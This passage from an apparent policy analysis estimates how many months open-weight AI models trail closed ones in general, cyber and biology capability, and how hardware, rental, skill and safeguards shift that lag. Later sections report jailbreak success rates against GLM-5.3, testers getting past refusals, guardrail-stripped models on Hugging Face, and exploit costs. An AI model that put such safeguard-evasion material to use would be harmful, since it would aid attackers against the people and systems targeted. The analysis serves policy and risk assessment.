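| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, nine tests | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, matched with GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 at release, Intelligence Index | 3.4 months |
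| Forum study, 2026 | Thresholds on 17 benchmarks | 8–10 months (private tests), 4–6 (public) |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Time to pass Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | 4.8 and 6 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | K3.1 Pro, Progress Index | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December |

### Why the estimates disagree

Measurements of the same model's lag can differ widely. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as closed models released two months earlier. It is also 2.2 months behind in the yaroslavvb series, but CAISI puts the lag at eight months.

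One likely cause is contamination. A benchmark is contaminated when its questions, or close copies of them, end up in a model's training data, so that a high score partly reflects memory. Training heavily on tasks that resemble a public test has much the same effect. Either would raise scores on public tests more than on private ones. GLM-5.2's results fit this pattern. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software repairs, it scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private test built by CAISI in which models rewrite programs in another language, it scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Epoch warns that the same problem may make its four-month figure too short.

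But the difference between public and private scores may have a cause other than contamination. PortBench is a harder test of a different skill, and GLM-5.2 may be worse at it. Private tests can also exaggerate the lag, because testers who want to keep their questions from a Chinese developer often run its model through an outside hosting company, and a badly configured host can lower the scores. This problem doesn't apply to CAISI, which ran the models on its own cloud servers and first checked that it could reproduce some of the developers' published results.

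The choice of tests affects the measured lag even without contamination. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 matched it on the Progress Index 130 days later. On the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose for the same era, the original R1 did not match o1-preview, and only its May 2025 update did, after 8.5 months. Their choice of starting model also affects their main finding, that catch-up time has halved with each era. The drop from 8.5 months to 4.8 is nearly a halving, but using the six months that GLM-5.2 took to pass GPT-5.2 gives a smaller drop.

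Researchers also differ on what counts as a match. Because scores are estimates, Epoch counts a statistical tie as a match. It recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the data, and counts a match if the open-weight model beats the closed one in at least 5% of them. An open-weight model that is probably still slightly worse can therefore qualify. If Epoch instead required the open-weight model's own score to be higher, the average lag would rise from four months to six. That increase is about as large as the difference between Epoch's headline figure and CAISI's finding on GLM-5.2. The looser rule suits testing whether a lag certainly exists, but the stricter rule is better for estimating how long the lag lasts, because the looser one underestimates it on average.

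The measures also differ in which models they compare. CAISI compares American models with Chinese ones, while Epoch and Raschka compare closed models with open-weight ones. The results are usually similar, because the best American models are closed and the best Chinese models are mostly open-weight. But Alibaba keeps some of its Qwen models closed, and Amazon released the open-weight Ergo on 1 December 2026, 175 days behind on Raschka's measure. An analyst of a rule for closed American developers should count open-weight models from every country.

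### Closed models that nobody outside can use

The estimates above count from when outsiders first get a closed model, which its developer may already have had for months. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days passed before it released Fable 5. Adding the 148 days that open-weight models took to surpass Fable 5 gives 262 days, or almost nine months.

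The right starting date for measuring the lag depends on the risk. For misuse, it is the release date, because outsiders cannot misuse a model through a service that doesn't exist yet. For theft, it is the end of training, which gives the longer lag, because a thief could take the weights from then on. For accidents inside the developer's own systems, a comparison with open-weight models isn't relevant, as the previous section explained.

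A lag measured only from models on general sale misses models offered to selected customers. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to a limited group, but CAISI's July report included it. It scored 80% on PortBench, against 61% for Opus 4.8, the only Anthropic model on general sale in CAISI's table of capability scores. Epoch gives the omission of such models as a second reason why its estimate of the lag may be too short, since a model needs enough public test results to get an ECI score.

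A rule could distort the measurement by delaying closed releases. If the government required a 30-day review before each closed release, the measured lag would shrink by up to 30 days even if open-weight developers made no extra progress. Comparisons of the lag before and after such a rule should allow for this.

### The dispute over CAISI's method

CAISI's eight months is the figure a federal agency would most naturally cite. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, traced most of the difference between DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American models to three tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 32% to GPT-5.5's 71% on a set of hacking challenges, 44% to 78% on PortBench, and 46% to 79% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. On the other six tests, the two models scored within seven points of each other.

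Those three tests also carry about half the total weight among the nine that CAISI ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI weights its five subject areas equally, then weights the tests within each area equally, and hacking and abstract reasoning had only one test each. CAISI ran only some of the hacking challenges and estimated the full test's score from those. It also scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the test's official leaderboard.

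Brand and Lambert's other objection is that CAISI ran every model in the same basic agent program with a fixed text budget. Developers train their models to work in richer programs such as Claude Code, where a model may do much better. The objection is fair for absolute scores, but its effect on the lag is harder to judge because closed models would also improve in their preferred programs. Brand thinks open-weight models are closer to the frontier in real use than Lambert does.

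CAISI has good answers to some of these objections. It committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, while DeepSeek had no obligation to do so when it chose what to publish. The tests with large differences are the ones that still had room to show a difference. Both models scored at least 96% on all three mathematics tests, and a test on which every model gets nearly full marks would show almost no lag even between models that are far apart. PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used are not public, so contamination is less likely to have affected their results.

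Eight months is a defensible estimate of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag, but a different mix of equally reasonable tests could have moved it by months. CAISI's next report, on GLM-5.2, added a second hacking test and included no test of abstract reasoning. The estimated lag fell from eight months to six, which may reflect a better open-weight model, but part of the fall could come from the change of tests.

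### The range to carry forward

For general capability in late 2026, a reasonable estimate of the lag is four to eight months, with six as the central figure. Epoch's stricter calculation gives six months, CAISI's two reports give six and eight, and Cloutier and colleagues give just under five and six. The 148 days for Fable 5 is about five months. Some users who work closely with the models have reached similar numbers by judgment. For example, the blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put K3 at least four months behind, with a median guess of six, despite its excellent benchmark results.

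An analyst should also run the calculation with a lag of two months, roughly what the most favorable release-day measurements show, and with a lag of ten months, the top of the range on private tests. If a rule's benefits exceed its costs even at two months, the disagreement over benchmarks hardly matters. If they do so only at ten, the case for the rule depends on the private tests being right. The private results deserve somewhat more weight than the public ones, because a real attacker's task will rarely resemble a published test question.

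A specific figure should replace the range where one exists. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports longer lags on narrower tests than Epoch's general figure of four months, with about seven months for working out furniture assembly from photographs and six to seven months for hacking.

The most common mistake is to quote the gap on the day of an impressive open release. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), citing K3's win over Fable 5 in a test of website code. Moonshot had not yet published the weights, and when it did, K3 was still 95 days behind on Raschka's measure. The gap also looked small in October, when 佘 reported that Artificial Analysis expected K3.1 Pro's weights to cut the distance between the best closed and open-weight models on its Intelligence Index from 12 points to 3. By 4 December the distance was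 back to 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), and Anthropic had released Fable 5.2.

That EconoTimes article also made an easy mistake when it reported that K3.1 Pro had reached a closed model's level "within 93 days". K3.1 Pro took 64 days, and the other 29 passed after its weights were public. Anyone who quotes a lag should give the date it refers to and say whether it is the lag at release, the lag on that date or an average.

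Converting points into months at a fixed rate is also unreliable. Epoch's average gap of 8 points corresponded to a lag of four months, but OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain about 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Part of the difference comes from Epoch's generous rule for ties, and part from the uneven pace of releases. Analysts who need the lag in months should measure it from release dates.

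## The lag in cyber and biological capability

Lawmakers would justify a frontier AI rule by the particular harms it prevents, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, so the analyst needs the lag in those capabilities as well as the general lag. Government institutes and research groups measured the cyber lag several times in 2026, and most of their results fall between four and seven months. The results for biology are harder to use because they don't convert into months.

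### Short tasks and long attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published its first estimate of the lag in cyber capability in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with older closed models on two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a single hacking skill. They range from tasks suited to a data analyst who knows little about security to tasks that require more than ten years' experience in the field. Each model attempted every task five times. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

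The other test is a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. AISI's headline range of 4 to 7 months combines the two tests. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the gap appears to have narrowed.

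In the simulated network, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was already behind the cyber frontier at the time. DeepSeek's lag in long attacks was therefore more than seven months, outside the headline range, while its lag on the short tasks was five months. AISI cannot tell whether a model that stalls partway through the network lacks a hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. It also has few such networks, so it treats their results as weaker evidence than those from the short tasks.

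AISI also cautions that it made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which makes every model look more dangerous than it would be against a well-run company. The most important caveat for a rule is that GLM-5.2 matched models from just before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had ever seen. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

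CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in the same month with different tests and reached a similar result. It judged the model's cyber capabilities comparable to those of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June, so the lag at release was 131 days, or 4.3 months. Lyptus Research, which measures the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, had earlier put GLM-5, a predecessor of GLM-5.2, 5.7 months behind the closed frontier.

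### Kimi K3 and the unfinished exploits

Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model that UK AISI and CAISI assessed together. They published their results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The two agencies could run only a few of their tests because of how Moonshot was hosting K3.

On average, K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already done so, and the best two succeeded six and seven times out of ten.

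The average and the single success support different estimates of the danger, because an attacker who can try again needs only one success. If attempts were independent, a model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and a model with a 60% chance would succeed at least once in two attempts 84% of the time. By this reasoning, K3 could already do what the closed models did, but it would need more attempts. However, a real company might notice the failed attempts, and one success in ten is weak evidence about the true rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

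The institutes' other test was ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. A model earns marks for each stage it reaches, from triggering a flaw to gaining full control, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 did not gain full control on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so on about 20.

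Those two figures give very different impressions. K3's score of 32% is more than half of the 57% that CAISI had recorded for Mythos Preview that month, which makes K3 look as though it is catching up. The count of complete exploits makes it look as though it has made no progress. If the harm in question is an unskilled criminal taking over people's browsers, the count of complete exploits is the better measure, because that criminal could not finish an incomplete exploit by hand. Partial marks would matter more if the attacker were skilled enough to do so.

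K3 was also further behind in exploit development than in general capability. On Raschka's measure, its general lag was 95 days, which dates back to OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 on 23 April. But CAISI scored GPT-5.5 at about 41% on ExploitBench, well above K3's 32%. UK AISI and CAISI did not give a lag in months, and their estimate of K3's overall cyber capability has a wide margin of error because it relies on this one benchmark.

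### GLM-5.3 and the conflicting scores

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released the weights after outside security partners evaluated the model. That puts the release at about 28 August, the date used here to calculate lags at release.

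Outside testers agree that GLM-5.3 was a large advance for open-weight models. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI, in its assessment of 17 September, called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) reports getting working exploits from it for six releases of the Firefox browser. The Firefox results aren't directly comparable with K3's on Chrome, but they show that an open-weight model could produce complete browser exploits within months of K3 failing to do so.

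The testers disagree about how far GLM-5.3 was behind the closed models. Z.ai's own scores are the most favorable and, taken literally, show no lag. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known security flaws, while Anthropic's Mythos 5 had scored 83.8%, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Axios reports that GLM-5.3 also beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

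Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic compare GLM-5.3 with an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic had released Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, to give them a head start on attackers with similar models. Fasano and colleagues write that "those models have now arrived". Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so if GLM-5.3 matched it in late August, the lag would be about 4.7 months.

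Epoch AI places GLM-5.3 lower. On the cybersecurity-only version of its index, GLM-5.3 scores 160, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. That is between GPT-5.4, from March, at 157 and two models from April, GPT-5.5 at 162 and Mythos Preview at 165. The resulting lag is 6-7 months, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

### Why the scores conflict

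Much of the conflict comes from the difference between finding a flaw and exploiting it. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, which is the skill CyberGym tests. But it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench by Z.ai's own figures, behind both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It was also weaker on other security benchmarks, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Epoch AI built its cyber index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model builds exploits. A model that is better at finding flaws than at exploiting them will therefore do worse on Epoch's index than on CyberGym.

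Memorization may also have raised GLM-5.3's scores. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which the security firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and gave them to the model. Memorized code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can spot the changes without understanding much about security. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so memorization inflates scores in general and doesn't necessarily favor GLM-5.3. It also can't explain all of the model's success. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 real projects, some of them decades old. That is good evidence of skill, but it can't be used to measure the lag because nobody ran a closed model on the same projects with the same effort.

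Anthropic and Epoch disagree less than they seem to, because their lags end on different dates. Mythos Preview was the first closed model to score 160 or more on Epoch's cyber index, on 7 April. GLM-5.3's weights came out 4.7 months later, which matches the lag implied by Anthropic's comparison. Epoch's estimate of six to seven months fits only if the count continues to October, when Epoch published that estimate.

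The two sources still differ on whether open-weight models have caught up with Mythos Preview. If Fasano and colleagues are right, the protection from a rule that kept Mythos Preview's abilities behind safeguards would have lasted less than five months. On Epoch's index, GLM-5.3 was still 5 points behind on 23 October, which puts the lag at at least six and a half months. Fasano and colleagues say that both models have strong capabilities for building complete exploits without human help, not that they score equally, and a model could meet that description and still fail more often. Epoch cautions that some of its scores rest on only a few tests, so a 5-point gap is not conclusive either.

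An analyst can get almost any lag for GLM-5.3 by choosing the test:

| Test | Closed model used to date the lag | Lag when GLM-5.3's weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | None; GLM-5.3 outscored Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| ExploitBench, models on general sale only | Fable 5 (9 June) | About 2.6 months |
| ExploitBench, including limited releases | Mythos Preview (7 April) | About 4.7 months |
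| Epoch's cyber index, first model to score at least as high | Mythos Preview (7 April) | About 4.7 months |
| Epoch's cyber index, strongest model that GLM-5.3 passed | GPT-5.4 (5 March) | About 5.8 months |
| Irregular's attack scenarios | GPT-5.2 (11 December 2025) | Up to 8.5 months |

Both ExploitBench rows use the 54.4% that Z.ai reports for GLM-5.3. CAISI measured Mythos Preview slightly higher, at 57%, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 at about 40%. Excluding Mythos Preview because the public could not buy it moves the starting date to June and shortens the lag by two months. Comparing results from two testers is risky, but they seem to have scored models in much the same way. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score, which implies less than 27.2% for GLM-5.2, and CAISI measured that model at 21% and 24%.

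The 8.5-month lag in the last row is an upper limit. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios in which an attack has to pass through several dependent stages, and the model completed three at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, and it followed a progression the firm first saw in closed models with GPT-5.2. GLM-5.3 may well be better than GPT-5.2 at these scenarios, which would make the lag shorter.

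The estimated lag also depends on whether it is measured from release dates or from a trend line. Epoch found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capability when it appeared, so a model on the old trend line would not have reached its level until November. If GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview, dating by that line would put an open-weight model two months ahead of the closed frontier, an absurd result that using release dates avoids.

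### A cyber figure for the calculation

The capability lag should be measured on tests that resemble the harm. To attack through an unknown flaw, someone has to find it and then exploit it, so people with an open-weight model can carry out the attack only when the model can do both. The lag for the whole attack is therefore the longer of the two lags. If open-weight models match closed ones at finding flaws after one month and at exploiting them after five, the lag is five months. An attacker who uses a publicly known flaw doesn't need to find one, and a skilled attacker can exploit a flaw without AI. For skilled attackers, the lag in finding flaws may be the only protection, and on CyberGym that lag had disappeared by August.

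A lag of four to seven months is reasonable for most cyber harms, with a central figure of five and a half. The low end comes from the short tasks and CAISI's finding on GLM-5.2, and the high end comes from the simulated network. Harms that depend on long attacks with little human help belong near the top of the range. For finding flaws alone, the calculation should also include a lag of zero.

It isn't clear that the cyber lag differs from the general one. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 found a lag of about four months in cyber and six overall, which implies that the cyber lag is shorter. Epoch AI's figures suggest that it is longer, at six to seven months in cyber and four in general capability. But Epoch's general figure is an average with a generous rule for ties, while its cyber figure describes a single day in October, eight weeks after the latest big open-weight release. CAISI's comparison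 is cleaner because it measures both lags for the same model on the same date.

### Biology

None of these figures can be applied directly to biological weapons. AISI says its cyber results support no inferences about other capabilities. The route to harm also differs, because a hacking model can carry out much of an attack itself and a tester can check whether it worked, while a model's advice on biology leads to harm only if a person then succeeds in a laboratory.

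Some of the most recent evidence on open-weight models concerns refusals, which reflect safeguards rather than capability. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested, which fits the absence of refusals in SaferAI's tests. CAISI states that its biology test assesses compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a long, confident and wrong answer would count as full help. GLM-5.2's compliance therefore does not show that it has caught up in biological capability.

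CAISI's general science tests come closer to measuring capability, but they mix biology with physics and chemistry. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, compared with 90.9% for Opus 4.8 and 92.9% for Mythos Preview. On FrontierScience, which uses harder olympiad problems, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5%, compared with 79.5% for Opus 4.8 and 83% for Mythos Preview. These gaps are much smaller than those in exploit development, which suggests that the lag in scientific knowledge may be short. But all three models got nearly full marks on GPQA Diamond, and neither test covers the practical problems of laboratory work.

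The nonprofit SecureBio helped build a test aimed at those problems, the *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros et al., 2025), which asks about difficulties that arise in virology laboratories. OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their own specialties. A closed model had therefore reached 43.8% by April 2025. Measuring the lag would also require the date on which an open-weight model reached the same score on the same questions. Many of the questions include images, so a text-only model such as GLM-5.2 could not take the full test.

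OpenAI's test of its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, is the closest thing to a measurement of the lag. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained gpt-oss to make it as capable as possible in biology, as a malicious user might. It still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had released 111 days before gpt-oss. They also found that gpt-oss was at most slightly better at biology than other open-weight models. These findings imply that open-weight models were at least three and a half months behind in biology in August 2025. The result is old and comes from the company that wanted to release the model, but few other tests have tried to measure what an open-weight model can do in biology after a deliberate effort to maximize its capability.

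Even a precise measure of the lag in test scores would not show whether the capability helps anyone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory. Some had help from the leading AI models of mid-2025, and the rest had only the internet. About four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed a core set of tasks, which was not a significant difference.

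So few people finished that the trial could have missed even a doubling of the success rate. Hong and colleagues also pooled the individual tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have hindered people slightly or helped them a lot. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence that the models made no difference. It did not test the models of 2026.

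The trial does help establish a baseline. On Epoch's general index, open-weight models passed o3 in early 2026, so anyone can now download a model at roughly the general level Hong and colleagues tested. If models at that level give novices little help, the release of open-weight models that capable did little harm, and a rule delaying it would have had little benefit. The lag that matters for a new rule begins when a closed model first gives a novice substantial help, and the trial cannot show whether the closed models of late 2026 have reached that point.

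An analyst who needs a figure for biology can use the general range of four to eight months as a placeholder, but should also test a much wider range of zero to twelve months. The science scores make a very short lag plausible, and the results from SecureBio and OpenAI don't rule out a long one. The analyst should also include a separate probability that closed models have become useful enough to a novice for the lag to matter. For biology, that probability may affect the result more than the length of the lag.

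## When a downloadable model becomes usable for harm

The lags in the last two sections end on the day a developer publishes the weights. For most attackers the effective lag ends later, because they may still lack the hardware or skill to use the model after downloading it. It ends much sooner for attackers who can already get the closed model to help them, since they don't need to wait for an open-weight one.

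A formula keeps these two adjustments apart. Let L be the capability lag, A the extra time that a group of attackers needs after publication, and q the share of the group who can get the same help from the closed model despite its safeguards. The effective lag is zero for that share and L + A for everyone else, so the group's average is

(1 − q) × (L + A).

If L is six months, A is two months and a quarter of the group gets past the safeguards, the average is six months.

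### Hardware

GLM-5.3 is the same size as GLM-5.2, according to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, so its weights also fill about 1.5 terabytes. Users can compress them to a quarter of that, about 380 gigabytes, with some loss of quality. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card that sold for just under $2,500 in 2025, has 32 gigabytes of memory. The compressed model would need twelve of these cards, costing about $30,000. A model of 2.8 trillion parameters, compressed the same way, would need 44, costing about $110,000. A criminal business could afford this hardware, though it is too much for a home computer.

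A user can also run such a model from a workstation's ordinary memory, which is cheaper but much slower. This might be enough for a few questions about laboratory work, but it would be far too slow for hacking runs like AISI's, which allowed each model up to 100 million tokens (fragments of words) per attempt.

Small models eventually catch up with large ones. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a single RTX 5090 matched the best closed models from 6 to 12 months earlier. In its data, a 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 passed OpenAI's o1 on Artificial Analysis' index just under eight months after o1's release.

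Those 6 to 12 months already include the capability lag, the time that open-weight models of any size took to catch up, because Epoch counted from the closed model's release. Adding the two would count the lag twice. Epoch put the average capability lag at 3.5 months in 2025, which suggests that fitting the capability onto a gaming card took roughly another 2.5 to 8.5 months. Epoch warns that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks. The finding also predates the hacking agents of 2026, and skill at long attacks may be harder to fit into a small model than the knowledge that exam-style benchmarks test.

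### Renting a model

Most attackers don't need to own hardware because they can rent access to a model. Other companies were hosting GLM-5.2 within a day of its release, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists subscriptions to Z.ai's coding service that include GLM-5.3, starting at $18 a month. For attackers willing to rent, the need for hardware adds only days to the lag.

Open-weight models are also cheap to run. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, AISI calculated that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. The gap was far larger between DeepSeek V4 Pro, at $0.28, and Opus 4.5, at $12.50. A full run at the simulated corporate network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so an attacker's costs could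 differ. The per-task figures also exclude every task that the cheaper model sometimes failed, and DeepSeek's $1.19 run stalled early.

The difference between $46 and $85 would hardly matter to an attacker with one valuable target, but low prices matter more when an attack takes many attempts. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, or about one in eight. Epoch AI put the cost of turning a published but not yet distributed Firefox fix into a working exploit at roughly $1,000. That is too much to spend on robbing one ordinary user, but very little if the attacker can rob thousands. The price will probably fall. Epoch AI found that the price per token at a given level of performance fell at least tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. At that rate, a $1,000 exploit would cost about $300 a year later.

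When criminals rent access to a hosted model, the hosting company can read their requests and cut them off. They can avoid most of this scrutiny by renting a bare server and installing the weights on it, but that costs more. If a large enough server cost $25 an hour (an invented figure), 30 days of continuous use would cost $18,000.

### Skill

A should cover only the difficulties that come from using a downloaded model in place of the closed one, such as setting it up and connecting it to tools. Only part of the shortfall in criminals' AI skills that Axios reported in June therefore belongs in A. Someone who plans to steal money with a hacking model must also choose victims and launder the proceeds, and would have to learn both even if the closed model had no safeguards. The same is true of the laboratory skill that a would-be bioterrorist needs.

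Those difficulties are shrinking. Z.ai ran many of GLM-5.3's tests inside Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program, so an attacker does not have to write the software that turns a model into an agent. Attackers can also prepare in advance. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so a group that had spent the summer running the older model could probably switch in days.

*GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, by Saxe, predicts that this kind of preparation will change how criminals work. Criminal hacking depends on people who sell access to networks, move payments and trade in tools. Saxe argues that no single task limits most of this activity, so a model that criminals can run privately and use for many tasks could help them more than a stronger model they can't access. He imagines hackers supervising teams of agents through each stage of a break-in. If he is right, groups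 that reorganize around today's open-weight models will need very little extra time to put a stronger one to use when it appears.

There is little public evidence of how fast this is happening. According to Blanco, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, noted that by 6 October nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Its weights had been available for more than five weeks by then. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models. The lack of attributed attacks is only weak evidence that attackers need at least a month, because victims seldom learn which model an attacker used and intruders can go unnoticed for months.

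### Z.ai's two-week hold

Developers can lengthen the lag themselves by releasing a model in stages. While Z.ai withheld GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios. Baptista and Chen report that the company said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the refusal training comes with the downloaded weights.

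The hold added little delay. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after it began offering the model as a service, and K3.1 Pro's after 12, so Z.ai's two-week hold was only slightly longer than a rival's schedule. Z.ai also released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, before the hold ended. If Flash has much of the larger model's hacking skill, attackers did not have to wait the full two weeks. In any case, the two weeks should not be counted in A, because the lags for GLM-5.3 in the previous section already run to the end of the hold.

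### Safeguards inside the weights

The safeguards remaining after release would hardly slow an attacker. AISI describes its tests of recent open-weight models as "largely unimpeded by safeguards". DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a few tasks, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates), but AISI easily got past the refusals. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow help with developing exploits. But the safeguards seemed potentially more resistant to jailbreaks than those of other Chinese open-weight models, which has some value on a hosted service.

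In simulated tests of GLM-5.3, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple techniques defeated the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells closed models partly on their safety, so outside confirmation of these rates would be valuable. The rates fit what the two government institutes found in earlier open-weight models. The exact rate makes little difference to the lag, because even if a safeguard stopped every one of these attacks, someone could still retrain the model to remove it.

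Attackers also don't each have to do the retraining themselves. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of open-weight models from which users have deliberately removed every guardrail. Hundreds are versions of gpt-oss, whose release OpenAI had delayed for extra safety testing. Guardrails on the largest models may last a little longer because retraining those models takes expensive hardware. GLM-5.3's Hugging Face page showed 410,074 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions but only three retrained ones, though one good copy without refusals would be enough for everyone else.

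### Filtering the training data

Training a model to refuse harmful requests leaves its dangerous knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to undo the refusal. A developer could instead remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. An attacker would then have to teach the model the subject.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had filtered certain material relevant to biological weapons. Further training on 300 million tokens of related text, over 10,000 steps, largely failed to restore the missing knowledge, and the filtering did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities. But the models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, so an attacker who already had the right documents could recover some of what the filter removed.

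The result may not carry over to GLM-5.3, which is more than a hundred times the size of those models. If it does, filtering could add months to A for a novice interested in biology, but less for a state that can assemble its own training data. Filtering looks much less promising for hacking, which is hard to separate from ordinary programming. Z.ai says GLM-5.3's cyber ability grew faster than the company expected as it scaled up post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training. All the improvement over GLM-5.2 came from that stage, so a well-funded attacker could in principle add hacking skill to published weights in the same way.

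"Unlearning" methods, which try to erase knowledge from a trained model, face similar doubts. Petropoulos and colleagues report criticism that these methods either damage useful abilities or are too easy to circumvent, but think it is far too early to dismiss the methods. An analyst should add nothing to A for filtering or unlearning until someone has tried hard to retrain the missing knowledge into the particular model and failed.

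### Gaps in the closed model's safeguards

The share of attackers who get past the closed model's safeguards, q, is certainly above zero, but it is harder to estimate than A because developers see only the misuse they catch. Claude's perfect record in the comparison with GLM-5.3 covers only the simple attacks that Anthropic tried. Anthropic runs a program for outside researchers to report ways around Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and the FAR.AI jailbreaks described by The Next Web show that other closed developers have the same problem. Saxe cites two Anthropic reports on hackers who used AI agents to run attacks, and one of the reports covers an espionage campaign.

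Some attackers don't need a jailbreak. Anthropic wants defenders to be able to use its models to scan their code for flaws, and a criminal who has obtained a company's code can make the same request. Stricter safeguards would lower q, but they would also block more requests from defenders.

### A novice, a criminal group and a state

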